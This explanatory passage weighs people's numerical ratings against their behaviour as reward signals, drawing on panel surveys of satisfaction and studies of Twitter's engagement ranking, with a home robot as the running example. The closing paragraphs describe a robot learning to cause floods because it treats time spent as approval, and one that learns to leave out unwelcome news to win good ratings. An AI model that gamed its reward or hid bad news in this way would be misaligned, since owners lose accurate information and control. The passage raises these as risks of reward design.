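Annual surveys of the same people can show whether their ratings predict what they do next. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used three such surveys, covering 20 years in Australia, 25 in Britain and 34 in Germany. Participants rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether participants had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the following year. These outcomes are all real behaviour, though people often have little choice about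 going into hospital.

People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that those who rated their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with their own average over the years, so it is not explained only by some people who habitually give low ratings and leave often.

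They also compared how well behaviour was predicted by the single rating and by a set of facts, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The rating did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. For job changes in Britain, the model with the rating explained 4.4% of the variation, against 2.0% for the model with the facts. Many of the differences were much smaller, such as 9.1% against 8.9% for German house moves. For Australian moves, the facts explained more of the variation than the rating did, 22.0% against 19.5%. The facts did not include objective measures of health, which would probably have predicted hospital stays better.

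Somebody who rates a job 2 and stays in it may be right to do both. The rating describes the present job, whereas the decision to leave also depends on what other jobs are available and how hard it would be to switch. Only about one person in ten changed jobs in a typical year. Similarly, an owner may rate a kitchen 3 because they are dissatisfied with it, but be unable to afford to renovate it.

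The chance of leaving rose almost in a straight line as ratings fell, especially over the part of the scale that most people used. Kaiser and Oswald see this as evidence that people can use a numerical scale for feelings systematically. If each step down the scale adds the same amount to the chance of leaving, the steps may also represent equal differences in feeling.

But this also requires the chance of leaving to rise evenly with dissatisfaction, and the noisy-rational formula in the previous section implies that it does not. Suppose four neighbouring ratings correspond to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% chances of leaving. Under that formula, equal steps in feeling produce equal steps in the log odds of leaving, but here the log odds rise by 0.75, 0.46 and 0.35. The straight line would then mean that the first step in feeling is about twice as large as the third. The data strongly support the order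 of the ratings, but they support equal spacing only under a particular account of how feelings lead to actions.

The surveys have two other limits that matter for a robot. Most answers lay between 4 and 7 on the British scale and between 7 and 10 on most of the German and Australian ones, so there is far less evidence about the bottom of the scale, where an owner would rate a flood. Participants were also rating homes and jobs they already had, so the surveys are good evidence for ratings of a kitchen the owner is standing in but weaker evidence for ratings of imagined ones.

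### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies already use behaviour as a reward on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts this system selected with what users said they wanted.

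In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts the ranking system would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about every post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. This compares ratings with choices only indirectly, because the ranking system selected posts by predicting what users would do.

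The posts selected for engagement expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the user's political opponents. They also made users feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the system had selected. Yet in earlier experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform when they had the engagement-based feed.

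One explanation is that the behaviour is misleading, because people react to provocative posts on impulse. The recent posts come from accounts users follow, so they largely control for the possibility that users deliberately chose to follow angry accounts. Another explanation is that the statements are inaccurate, because people may be embarrassed to admit what they enjoy. Users reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading the engagement-based posts, which fits either explanation. Milli and colleagues found similar differences in the posts' content when a language model, rather than the users, judged it. This makes it unlikely that users had misread the posts, but it doesn't verify what they said they wanted.

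A more recent experiment weakens the idea that people need hostile posts to enjoy themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of three feeds: one based on engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Enjoyment was again self-reported, but participants were judging a feed they had used for weeks rather than single posts.

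A person's engagement and approval can also differ when neither is a mistake. Someone who writes an angry reply to a post may have good reason to answer it and still want to see fewer like it. Similarly, an owner may spend two hours mopping up a flood and two minutes in a clean kitchen, so a robot that counted time spent as approval would learn to cause floods. The question the researchers asked Twitter users is easy to adapt to this case by asking the owner whether they would like more evenings like this one.

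Milli and colleagues used the answers to such questions to build a feed of the posts each user said they valued most. The feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. Similarly, a robot trained on its owner's ratings of its messages could learn to leave out unwelcome news, such as that the dishwasher is about to leak.
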